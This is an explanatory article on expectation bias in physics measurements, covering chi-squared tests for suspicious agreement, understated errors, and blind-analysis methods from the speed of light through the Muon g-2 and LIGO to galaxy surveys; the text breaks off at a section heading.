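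Physicists can look for this pattern with a statistic called chi-squared. They divide the gap between each measurement and a reference value by the measurement's stated error, then square the results and add them up. If the stated errors are right and the measurements scatter independently around the reference value, the total should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of measurements minus the number of quantities estimated from them. For laboratories B to E, chi-squared is 3.0 when the reference values are the averages of earlier results and 7.1 when the reference is the true value. Results from unbiased laboratories would on average fit the true value better, because an average of a few earlier results has its own error.

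Values that are too close together make chi-squared too small, and understated errors make it too large. The same set of measurements can have both faults, and they can cancel out in the total.

### The speed of light

The speed of light is exactly 299,792.458 km/s, because it has defined the metre since 1983. *Uncertainty* (Beauchemin and Staley, 2026) traces that figure to a 1972 measurement with an error of about one metre per second. Four results from the 1930s and early 1940s were much less accurate. The 1927 value below comes from *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* (Bokulich and Bocchi), and the later values come from *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022).

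| Year | Experimenters | Speed (km/s) | Error (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Michelson | 299,796 | 4 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 |

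The four results from 1935 to 1941 are between 16 and 22 km/s too low; Klein and Roodman put the shift at 17 km/s. Around the true value, their chi-squared is 17.5 for four degrees of freedom, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. The results are also unusually close to each other. Around their own average, their chi-squared is 0.13 for three degrees of freedom, and agreement that close would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

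The physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, noticed this in 1957. He counted eight results from the period, by six investigators using four methods, that agreed about twice as well as their errors implied. He thought it unlikely that such different methods would all be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. He blamed expectation bias, in which the experimenter gets a result close to the accepted value, and "Then he stops!" *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) attributes the pattern largely to peer pressure but does not test that explanation.

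Several details weaken the case. Michelson's 1927 value was nearly right, and the 1935 result was 22 km/s below it, about three times their combined error. Agreement with an accepted value could therefore explain only the later low results, not the first. Birge also estimated the 1935 error of 6 km/s himself, after separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. The spread of all the observations gives an error of 13.3 km/s, which puts the result less than one and a half errors from the true value.

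Isaac also notes that Anderson and Hüttel originally published lower values, 299,764 and 299,768 km/s. The figures in the table include a later correction, suggested by Birge, for how light travels through air. With the values as first published, the four results have a chi-squared of 0.64 around their average, and agreement at least that close would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Much of the close agreement in the table therefore did not come from Anderson and Hüttel deciding when to stop. Birge, who had recommended 299,776 km/s as early as 1934, may have influenced it, but his correction was valid and moved both values towards the true value.

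A correction that produces agreement can also be right. In 1907, Rosa and Dorsey reported the speed of light as 299,710 km/s, with an error of 30 km/s. Birge later corrected their result to 299,790 km/s, which is close to both Michelson's 1927 value and the modern one.

Engineers helped end the run of low values. During the Second World War, operators of a British radar system for guiding bombers found that using the official speed of light caused systematic errors in distance, which a higher value largely removed. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when he compared American radar measurements with distances surveyed on the ground. He checked his equipment and calculations for faults, then used the surveyed distances to calculate a speed of 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s.

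### Feynman's story about the electron

The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known bandwagon story in his speech "Cargo Cult Science". Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged drops of oil, and got a value slightly too low because he used the wrong viscosity for air. In Feynman's version, later physicists published slightly higher values one after another until they reached the right one, because they looked harder for mistakes in results far above Millikan's.

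Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of a 1986 paper, confirm that an incorrect viscosity put Millikan's value off by 0.6%, three times his stated error. The gradual climb in later values is harder to confirm. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) repeats the story but cites only Feynman. Isaac also counts the case as a bandwagon, but says that a different method, X-ray diffraction, overturned the oil-drop value. Physicists who repeated Millikan's experiment with the same viscosity would have got similar values even if they had never heard of his result, so this shared error could explain much of the delay in correcting it.

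Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* reports that Millikan claimed to have published every drop he studied over 60 days, but his notebooks show that he left some out. He had good reasons for many of these omissions, such as faulty equipment, but he dropped a few because their charges were too far from the value he believed in. Leaving those out would make his results look more consistent than they were, but it does not account for the 0.6% error, which came from the value he used for the viscosity of air.

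Jeng describes a more convincing example of one result influencing another. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02, with an error of 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments, reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, and said that 1.0 was within his error. A shared method does not easily explain this change, because Barnett's earlier experiments had given roughly the right answer.

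### Four quantities from particle physics

Single examples are easy to cherry-pick, so Klein and Roodman compared many measurements at once. They examined measurements of the lifetimes of the neutron and the short-lived neutral kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. For each measurement, they looked up the published average at the time it was made. They then calculated how well the measurements agreed with those earlier averages and with the values accepted in 2004.

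| Reference value | Chi-squared | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Average published before each measurement | 131.2 | 83 |
| Value accepted in 2004 | 249.7 | about 82 |

As in the invented example, the measurements fitted the earlier averages much better than the accepted values. Independent measurements with no shared errors should fit the accepted values better. But the measurements did not fit the earlier averages well either. If the stated errors had been right, chance would produce a chi-squared as high as 131.2 less than one time in 1,000. The errors would have to be about 26% larger to give the expected chi-squared for the earlier averages, and 75% larger for the accepted values. So these physicists understated their errors by either standard, and their results were not clustered too tightly around the earlier averages.

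Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and admit that their choice of quantities was selective. They also give two explanations that involve no bias. Experimenters may have used the same techniques, with a flaw nobody had yet noticed, or they may all have lacked a correction that physicists worked out only later. Either would make old measurements agree with each other and differ from modern ones. The test therefore shows that successive measurements were not independent, but not whether the experimenters' expectations were the reason.

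They mention two other results that people cite as suspiciously good agreement. For the average lifetime of B mesons, chi-squared was 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value that low about 2% of the time. For a combined analysis of solar neutrino data, chi-squared was 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value that low about 20% of the time, so this result needs no special explanation.

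### What history plots leave out

The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles measurements of particles, publishes graphs of how its recommended values have changed. Some of the values drift smoothly towards the modern one, and university teachers, such as BenZvi in *Physics 403*, use the graphs to illustrate the bandwagon effect. But each point in the *History plots* (2024) is a value from one edition of the group's review, not a new experiment. Most are averages, and successive averages contain many of the same measurements.

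Suppose ten old measurements average 90 and the true value is 100. Ten new laboratories, none of them biased, then each publish exactly 100. If every measurement counts equally, the average rises to 90.9 after the first new result, 93.3 after the fifth and 95 after the tenth. A graph of the average would climb slowly towards the true value even though every new laboratory was right. Klein and Roodman therefore went back to the individual measurements.

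Compilers of averages can also make agreement look better than it is. Costello and Watts (2023), in *Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results*, note that the Particle Data Group may exclude a result that is clearly inconsistent with others it considers more reliable, and that the group admits its criterion is sometimes subjective. In 1980 the group warned about experimenters who keep making corrections until their results match earlier ones, and added that compilers may have the same weakness.

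Sudden jumps in a plot don't prove a bandwagon effect either. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* quotes the group's explanation that large changes usually follow important new data or the removal of old data. The error bars also cover only 68% of the likely values, so about a third of old values should be more than one error bar from the true value. But some shifts are much too large to explain this way. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, all made before 1973, of a parameter for CP violation, a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differ from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the change.

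### Errors that are too small

Physicists have understated their errors more often than they have agreed too closely. Youden observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. Laboratories often based those errors on how much their own repeated readings varied, which reveals random error but not a fault that affects every reading equally. Some early errors were not really estimates. Beauchemin and Staley describe how Marie Alfred Cornu gave an error of 300 km/s for his 1876 measurement of the speed of light because that was the precision he had aimed for. His value of 300,400 km/s was about 600 km/s too high.

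Henrion and Fischhoff compared measurements of several constants with later values and found, according to Jeng, that physicists had understated their errors in every case but one. The exception was the ratio between the ohm as defined in theory and the ohm as maintained by the US National Bureau of Standards. Experimenters knew that this ratio should be one if their calibrations were correct. Their results clustered so closely around one that the odds of this happening by chance were 1 in 200. They may have overstated their errors, but this was also the only case where everybody knew the right answer, which suggests that knowing it influenced the results.

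In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between each pair by their combined error. If errors followed a bell curve and scientists estimated them correctly, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five times their combined error, but the actual proportion was far higher.

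| Type of measurement | Pairs more than 2 errors apart | Pairs more than 5 errors apart |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

In the comparisons between laboratories, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as a pollutant in a sample, without knowing the expected value or each other's results. Their results disagreed most often, as one would expect if knowing earlier results draws measurements together in other fields. But the comparisons covered chemistry and toxicology as well as physics, so the measurements may simply have been harder to make.

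Bailey also found that physics measurements published closer together in time agreed better, whereas medical ones did not. He attributes this to either expectations or shared methods, but he cannot separate the two with his data. The typical physics measurement had an error about 20% to 30% smaller than stated, while a minority were wrong by far more than they should have been. Bailey thinks extreme disagreements in physics would be even more common without the influence of expectations.

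Bailey discusses an earlier paper by Jeng that used nearly the same method on 315 particle quantities and found fewer extreme disagreements. But Jeng left out the 20% of measurements that contributed most to each quantity's chi-squared, which would remove many of the worst errors. Physicists do sometimes publish results that contradict everyone else's. In 1996 a German team reported a value for the strength of gravity that differed from the accepted one by 50 times the error, and took eight years to find the faulty assumption that caused the discrepancy.

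An understated error can make a result look like a discovery. In 2022 the CDF collaboration reported a mass of 80.433 ± 0.009 GeV for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. The best theory predicted 80.357 ± 0.006 GeV. Costello and Watts argue that the usual way of combining results ignores small, unknown differences between experiments. When they allowed for those differences, the CDF result no longer differed significantly from the prediction.

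### Cosmological parameters

Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, found signs of both faults in cosmology. They collected 637 measurements, published between 1990 and 2010, of 12 quantities that describe the universe, such as its rate of expansion. They mostly used results published in 2011 from WMAP, a satellite that mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang, as the correct values. They then divided each measurement's distance from the correct value by the measurement's stated error.

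Before 2000 the average distance was close to twice the stated error, and later it fell to about the same size as the stated error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average distance should be about 0.80 times the stated error, so the early errors should have been about two and a half times as large, and the later ones about 25% larger. Croft and Dailey assumed that the average should be 1, and therefore concluded that cosmologists had once understated their errors by half but now estimated them correctly.

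Measurements of the density of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, have agreed more closely with an earlier value than their errors predict. Of 28 measurements published from 2003 onwards, only two were more than one error bar away from the WMAP value, when about nine should have been. If the measurements were independent, chance would produce two or fewer about once in 450 times. A single result four error bars away contributes 16 of their total chi-squared of 22.7, and the other 27 contribute less than 7 between them. The outlier therefore makes the total look normal for 28 measurements, even though the rest agree unusually closely.

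However, the 28 measurements were not independent, as they came from about 11 groups, some of which may have used the same data. Some groups probably also included earlier WMAP results in their calculations, which would automatically bring their results closer to the WMAP value. Cosmologists may also have overstated their errors out of caution. Croft and Dailey could not separate these explanations from confirmation bias, and suggested that cosmologists use blind analysis more widely.

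## Blind analysis in particle physics: hiding the answer from the analyst

In 1932, Frank Dunnington warned about unconsciously working towards a certain value. He had already hidden the answer from himself in his own measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, on which earlier results disagreed widely. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, explains that the answer was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington had his machinist make this angle close to 340 degrees and keep the exact figure secret. A difference of one degree would change the answer by about 0.3%. Dunnington made all his corrections without knowing the result, and measured the angle only when he was ready to publish.

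Few other physicists did anything similar until about 1990. Modern experiments are usually too complicated for one secret dimension to hide the answer, so physicists have developed several other methods.

### How slightly biased cuts create a signal

Particle detectors record huge numbers of events, such as decays and collisions. Most are background, meaning events of no interest that can resemble the signal. Physicists remove background with cuts, which are rules such as "keep only events above this energy". Often a range of thresholds would work equally well, but the number of events that survive varies by chance from one threshold to the next. An analyst who can see the signal grow or shrink may settle on a threshold that makes the signal look stronger.

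Klein and Roodman calculate how much this could matter. Suppose that 2,500 background events lie in the region where a new particle would appear, and that each of ten cuts should keep 90% of them. About 2,500 × 0.9^10 = 872 should survive, with a typical chance error of √872, or about 30. If the analyst has chosen each cut so that it keeps 1% more events than it should (90.9%), about 963 survive. The false signal, in standard deviations, is:

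(1.01^10 − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9^10) ≈ 3.1

Chance alone would produce an excess of about three standard deviations roughly once in 1,000 searches. Particle physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery, but three would attract a lot of attention.

Klein and Roodman concede that an average bias of 1% is hard to reach. The number of events that survive the first cut typically varies by only about 0.7%, so the analyst would have to tune aggressively or start with a lucky fluctuation. Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, simulates a milder case. An imaginary student applies ten cuts to about 2,500 events. He sets each threshold between 0.88 and 0.92, always picking the value that gives the strongest signal, and has no other reason to prefer one value in that range. In 1,000 simulated datasets that contained only background, this produced an average signal of 1.1 standard deviations and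 raised the chance of a three-standard-deviation result from 0.2% to 4.5%.

Physicists have made much cruder choices in real experiments. In the 1960s a team reported that the peak for a particle called the A2 meson was split in two, and theorists tried to explain why. Oser says the team had thrown out whole runs of data in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complex that they could always find something wrong with a run.

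### Hiding the region where a signal would appear

Physicists on experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for the decay of a neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, forbids this decay. The experiment could have detected it even if it happened only once in 100 billion kaon decays, so a single event would have mattered. Almost any event looks odd in some way if physicists examine it closely enough, which gives them an excuse to discard it or keep it.

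The team knew where real decays would appear on a graph of mass against sideways momentum. They drew a box around that area and let nobody look at the events inside until they had chosen their cuts using events outside it. They then opened the box and found it empty, which let them set an upper limit on how often the decay can happen.

This method is now standard for rare decays, but it fails if physicists don't know where the signal would be, as in a search for a new particle of unknown mass. Physicists must also be able to estimate the background inside the box from the events outside it. If they need the signal events to check how well the detector works, they must use another method. The box should start larger than the final signal region, because the team can shrink it later but cannot enlarge it into an area they have already seen.

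### Hiding the number

The KTeV collaboration measured ε′/ε, a number that describes CP violation in kaon decays. Two earlier experiments had given answers 2.5 standard deviations apart, so any new result was likely to favour one of them. KTeV's software showed the physicists only a disguised value:

displayed value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

The computer chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. C came from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 (in units of 0.0001), whereas theorists expected a true value between a few units and 15. Suppose the true value was 20, C was 35 and the sign was negative. The physicists would see −20 + 35 = 15. If a correction then raised the true value by 2, the displayed value would fall to 13. They would know how much the correction changed the result, but not whether it moved the result towards either earlier experiment.

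In practice the team had to reveal the sign early so they could fully evaluate some of their errors. The constant still hid the answer until a week before they announced it.

A secret constant does not hide the result if a graph reveals it. The BABAR collaboration at Stanford studied differences between the decays of B mesons and their antimatter counterparts. Other measurements pointed to a value of about 0.7 for the quantity being measured, and anyone who plotted the decay times of the two kinds of meson separately could see roughly how large the difference was. BABAR's physicists therefore reversed the time axis for one kind and shifted the whole graph by a secret amount. They also avoided drawing the fitted curve over the data, because its smooth shape would have shown the difference. By their third published result, they had found it simpler to plot both kinds together so that the difference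 cancelled out.

### Hiding how many events there are

Some results depend directly on a count, which an analyst could work out from the data no matter what the fitting program displayed. Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada measured the flow of neutrinos from the Sun by counting neutrons that the neutrinos knocked loose in a tank of heavy water. They had already published one measurement and did not want it to influence the second.

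Cosmic-ray muons also knock neutrons loose, and the physicists normally discarded everything detected within 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, they left a secret gap in this rule, which let in an unknown number of extra neutrons. With only this change, they would have known that the true count was no higher than the one they saw, so they also removed a secret 20% to 40% of all events. If the data contained 1,000 real neutrons and 600 extra ones, and 30% of the total were removed, the analysts would see 1,120 and could not tell whether the true number was 700 or 1,300. The final result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, close to the earlier 5.09 million.

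The extra events must look almost exactly like real ones, or analysts will learn to recognise them. Removing events can also reveal what fraction was removed. Oser gives the example of a detector that records a calibration signal every five seconds. If the software removes some of those signals too, anyone can count the missing ones and calculate the fraction.

Physicists can instead develop their analysis on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest, as other scientists do with a holdout. Klein and Roodman think this is the only one of these methods researchers can readily use when they don't know where a signal might be. In one search for gravitational waves, physicists tuned their analysis on 10% of the data and left that part out of the final result.

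Withholding data prevents analysts from tuning cuts to chance patterns, but they may still learn the approximate answer from the open part. The method also fails if the detector behaved differently while recording the withheld part, or if the open part is too small to reveal rare background. If a 10% sample contains no background events, the other 90% could still plausibly contain about 27. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blinding method can work when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time.

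### The muon experiment's secret clock

Physicists on Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment used both secret equipment settings and secret constants. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Its strength as a magnet depends on a number, g, that is slightly larger than 2, and the Standard Model predicts how much larger. A measured value that differs from the prediction could be a sign of unknown particles. An earlier experiment at Brookhaven had found such a difference, so the Fermilab physicists knew which answer would be exciting.

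The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab stored muons in a magnetic ring and timed how fast their magnetic axes rotated. The timing depended on a clock that nominally ticked 40 million times a second (40 MHz). In March 2018 two scientists from outside the collaboration set it to a slightly different frequency and told nobody, according to Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the frequency as between 39.997 and 39.999 MHz. If it was 39.998 MHz and the analysts assumed 40, they would calculate a rotation rate 50 parts per million too high. The possible settings covered a range about 400 times as wide as the error on the final result, so the analysts could not work out the answer precisely enough to aim for it. A second secret clock let the team check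 that the first was stable.

Five teams analysed the rotation data, each with its own secret constant in the software, so they could not steer towards one another's results either. After they had finished and reviewers had checked their work, the teams all switched to one shared constant, also secret. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, report that comparing the results then exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses used for the final average, and that correcting them changed the results by a few parts per billion. The collaboration learned the clock's true frequency only when every part of the calculation was complete and frozen. The decision to unblind had to be unanimous, according to the abstract of *Double Blinding Procedure for Muon g-2*.

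The first result, published in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. The final result in 2025 gave (g − 2)/2 as 0.001165920705, with an error of 127 parts per billion. By then the apparent conflict with theory had disappeared because theorists had changed their prediction. Their 2020 figure relied on data from electron–positron collisions. Newer collision data disagreed with the older data, so in 2025 they used calculations of the strong nuclear force instead.

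Blinding did not prevent mistakes. While working on the last batch of data, the physicists found three corrections to their two earlier results, including one for a sign error. Together, the corrections moved those results by 50 and 98 parts per billion. But the physicists settled the corrections before unblinding the new result, so they could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

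### LIGO's false signal

LIGO, an American observatory, searches for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space predicted by Einstein. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. LIGO's scientists and their European partners at Virgo wanted to practise judging a possible discovery, so they let a team of about five people secretly add false signals to the detectors. The team could add several signals or none, and any it added left traces in data channels that everyone else had promised not to look at.

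On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded what looked like two black holes or neutron stars spiralling into each other. According to LIGO's account of the exercise, the analysts estimated that noise would produce such a signal once in 7,000 years. They asked astronomers to look for an afterglow, wrote a paper and submitted their work to an independent committee. On 14 March 2011, at a meeting that about 400 people attended in person or by video, the two collaborations voted unanimously that they had enough evidence to announce a detection, then opened an envelope and learned that the signal had been planted for the exercise.

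The analysts had identified two black holes, but the team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star. The analysts also placed the source in the wrong part of the sky. Both discrepancies came from bugs in the software that produced the false signal, and the analysts recovered the right values once they accounted for the bugs. The exercise showed that they could recognise a strong signal, but one example could not show how often they would mistake noise for a signal.

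In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein recall that colleagues who badly wanted a discovery knew the 2010 signal might be a fake, while those who thought the detectors were too weak still had to treat it as possibly real. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, no injection team was active. Colleagues still checked the secret channel for an injection, found none, and reused the checklist from 2010.

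### OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos

Physicists on the OPERA experiment used a blind analysis and still got the wrong answer. They timed neutrinos travelling about 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September 2011 they announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have.

Two members of the collaboration, Autiero (2011) and Wilquet (2011), describe the measurement in their slides as a blind analysis in which the team opened a "box" at the end. Falk (2011) explains in lecture notes that the analysts used obsolete timing from 2006 as their reference, so the arrival time they calculated was meaningless until they put in up-to-date values.

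Critics suspected the statistical method, because each pulse of protons that produced the neutrinos lasted 10,500 nanoseconds. The team repeated the measurement that autumn with pulses of about three nanoseconds. Twenty neutrinos again appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early, according to *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012). This largely ruled out the statistical explanation, but the repeat measurement used the same timing equipment as the first.

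A revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes two timing faults. A badly connected optical cable had delayed the time signal to the underground clock by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos' journey look too short. The clock also ran slightly fast, which made the journey look longer, by up to 74 nanoseconds. After both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early. A new measurement in May 2012, reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), gave 0.6 nanoseconds. Both results are within the measurement uncertainty.

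The team had measured the cable's delay correctly in 2006 and again in 2007. Cosmic-ray muons that passed through both OPERA and a neighbouring detector later showed that the fault began around August 2008. Hiding the answer from the analysts could not reveal the loose connection, because every analysis relied on it. The physicists would probably have had less reason to recheck the cable if the fault had shifted the answer by only five nanoseconds.

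### Rules for unblinding

A collaboration needs to decide in advance who can authorise unblinding. At BABAR, colleagues outside the analysis team reviewed each result while it was still hidden, and the team made changes before anyone saw the answer. Oser recommends that analysts list every check they would run if the answer were absurd, and run them all before unblinding. They should also write down which checks they will do afterwards and what they might change as a result.

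Suppose the E791 physicists had opened their box and found three events that were obviously background, which a cut they forgot to apply would have removed. Klein and Roodman would let them either keep the events and report a weaker limit, or apply the missing cut and estimate how much this late decision affected the result. Ideally, they would have chosen between these options before opening the box. Either way, they could not adjust a cut just to remove a particular event.

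Analysts can still correct a mistake they find after unblinding. Oser advises them to publish the original blind answer, explain the mistake, and give the corrected answer with a warning that it is no longer blind. Physicists in Irvine, California, did something similar in 1985 when they tested Newton's law of gravity to one part in 10,000. Until they finished, they knew one of their test masses only to within 1%. They published the result they got when they learned the exact mass, and later published improvements to the analysis.

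### Delay, missed surprises and Golub's objection

Some physicists complain that blinding slows them down. Klein and Roodman reply that it has slowed analyses only because analysts check their work more carefully before unblinding, though they give no figures. Others think several independent analyses offer enough protection, but if the second team knows the first team's answer, it may stop checking as soon as it gets the same one. The muon teams avoided this by using different secret constants.

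A more serious worry is that physicists will miss something unexpected in the data they have hidden. Klein and Roodman quote the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was looking for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had suggested it happened less than once in a million decays, so the team concentrated on reducing background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN had seen the decay about once in 10,000. Richter changed one setting and found the signal, which "could have been seen on the first day".

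Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, uses this story as an example of blinding obstructing an experiment. But Richter blames the earlier result and doesn't mention blinding, so the story is at least as good an example of how an expected answer misleads people. It does show that a hidden region could conceal a large surprise, and Klein and Roodman suggest that physicists look at a small part of the data openly to catch one.

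Golub mainly argues that physicists have adopted a burdensome solution to a problem they may not have. He points out that published values of particle properties shifted when precision improved greatly, which suggests that new techniques caused the shifts rather than changes in what people expected. He is right that this history proves little. He adds that blinding makes unknown errors harder to find, and notes that KTeV had to reveal its secret sign to study errors properly. That is a real drawback, though KTeV still kept its answer hidden. His claim that the Irvine group published a result they knew to be wrong is weaker, because a result that someone later improves was not necessarily wrong.

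Golub would rather rely on physicists' character. But the bias that worried Dunnington is unconscious, so honest people can have it too.

### Results before and after blinding

A few striking results in physics have disappeared under blind analysis. In 1981 William Fairbank's group reported particles with a third of an electron's charge. Luis Alvarez suggested adding secret random numbers to the measurements. The group did this with new data, and after they subtracted the numbers at the end, the charges no longer clustered at one third. Oser also describes physicists who thought they had discovered a particle in heavy-ion collisions. They took new data, developed their analysis on one part and applied it to the rest, where the signal did not appear. In the 1980s several teams detected gamma rays from an object called Cygnus X-3, typically at three or four standard deviations. Later teams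 using blind analyses and far more sensitive detectors saw nothing.

None of these cases isolates the effect of blinding. The first two used new data, in which a chance fluctuation would probably have disappeared even without blinding, and the Cygnus X-3 teams also had better detectors. People remember such cases because the results changed. By contrast, Sudbury's blind result agreed with its earlier one, and Fermilab's agreed with Brookhaven's, whose analysts had used secret constants too.

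Neither Klein and Roodman nor Oser cites an experiment in which physicists analysed the same data with and without blinding. Someone could run one by giving many teams simulated data with a known true answer, telling every team what result to expect, and hiding the result from half of them while they work. Until then, the case for blinding in physics rests mainly on how it works. Simulations show that small, defensible choices can create a false signal, and analysts who cannot see the signal cannot make those choices to suit it. This is a good reason to hide the answer when doing so has few drawbacks, but it does not show how many published results blinding has changed.

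## Blinding cosmological results in galaxy surveys

Particle physicists can often hide a result from themselves with one secret number. Blinding is harder for astronomers who map galaxies, because they estimate many quantities at once from several kinds of measurement and know what rival teams have published. They need to disguise the data thoroughly but still be able to find mistakes in it.

### The disputed clumpiness of matter

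Much of the rivalry concerns how clumpy the matter in the universe is. Gravity has been drawing matter together since the Big Bang. Astronomers measure how clumpy matter was early on from the cosmic microwave background, which is light from when the universe was about 370,000 years old. They use the standard model of cosmology to calculate how clumpy it should be today.

They check this prediction with weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. The distortion is too small to measure in one galaxy, but it is similar for galaxies close together on the sky, so it shows up in averages over millions of pairs. Astronomers summarise the clumpiness as:

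S8 = σ8 × √(Ωm / 0.3)

σ8 measures how much the density of matter varies from place to place on scales of roughly 40 million light years, and Ωm is the share of the universe's energy that is matter.

*KiDS-Legacy* (Wright, Stölzner and colleagues, 2025) notes that all but one of the recent lensing surveys had found a lower S8 than the microwave background implies. The standard model might be wrong, or astronomers might misunderstand how matter behaves on small scales, where exploding stars and black holes push gas around. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) gives an S8 of 0.836 for the microwave background, with an error of about 0.012. The Dark Energy Survey (DES), which photographed an eighth of the sky from Chile, had found 0.776 ± 0.017 from its first three years of data, and anyone analysing the next set of data would know both numbers.

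### Why hiding the final numbers is not enough

For its first-year results, the DES team multiplied the galaxy shapes by a secret number in its lensing analyses. In the analysis that combined lensing with galaxy positions, it hid the final values, for example by adding secret offsets to them. Muir, Bernstein and colleagues (2019), in *Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments*, explain why hiding the final values offers weak protection. Somebody may forget to run the code that adds the offset, or be tempted to look at the values without it. A graph can also reveal the result, as it could at BABAR, if an analyst overlays a familiar model's predictions on the measurements.

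Cosmologists cannot hide just the region where a signal would appear, as physicists do when searching for rare decays, because almost all their data affect the result. They also have more than one result to hide. The DES team wanted to disguise both σ8 and w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy never changes.

Muir and colleagues set two main requirements for a disguise. It must be able to move the result into or out of the range the team expects, without the team knowing whether it has. It must also leave the outcome of error checks unchanged. A team also has to decide whether to accept earlier results as true and build them into the analysis, or to compare its own result with them. If it plans to compare them, it needs protection from their influence.

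### Altering the catalogue

The earliest practical place to disguise the data is the catalogue, the list of galaxies with their positions, shapes and other properties. The Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), which measured weak lensing from another telescope in Chile, used three versions of its shape catalogue. One was real, and the other two contained altered shapes that changed S8 by up to two standard errors, or about 0.04. The real version was equally likely to give the highest, middle or lowest value of S8. Matthias Bartelmann, who was outside the team, kept secret which version was real.

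The team analysed all three versions, so its members could see the real answer but not identify it. They could probably also see which way a correction moved S8, since it would usually move all three values in the same direction. This gave less protection than the KTeV experiment's secret plus or minus sign, because someone who wanted a higher S8 would know which corrections to favour.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) measures galaxies' redshifts, the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched their light. Astronomers can convert redshifts into distances using a model of the expansion, then map the galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded and so study dark energy.

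The galaxies' positions on the sky were already public, so the DESI team disguised the redshifts. Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme*, describe the procedure for the first data release:

1. The software picks a secret model of dark energy at random from a list of 1,000.
2. It uses the secret model to convert each galaxy's redshift into a distance.
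3. It uses a public reference model to convert that distance back into a redshift, and puts the new redshift in the catalogue.

Suppose a galaxy has a redshift of 0.80, and the secret model puts it 2% further away than the reference model does. The catalogue will then give its redshift as about 0.82. Analysts who use the reference model to convert this redshift to a distance will get the larger distance, so the data will look like they came from a universe with different dark energy.

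A second shift imitates faster or slower growth of clumps. Galaxies fall towards nearby clumps, which slightly changes their redshifts, so the software adjusts each galaxy's redshift according to the density of galaxies around it. The software also gives galaxies different weights to imitate possible traces of unusual conditions just after the Big Bang. The team limited the change in the distance scale to 3% and the change in the growth rate to 10%, roughly the uncertainty in each before DESI.

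### Shifting the summary statistics

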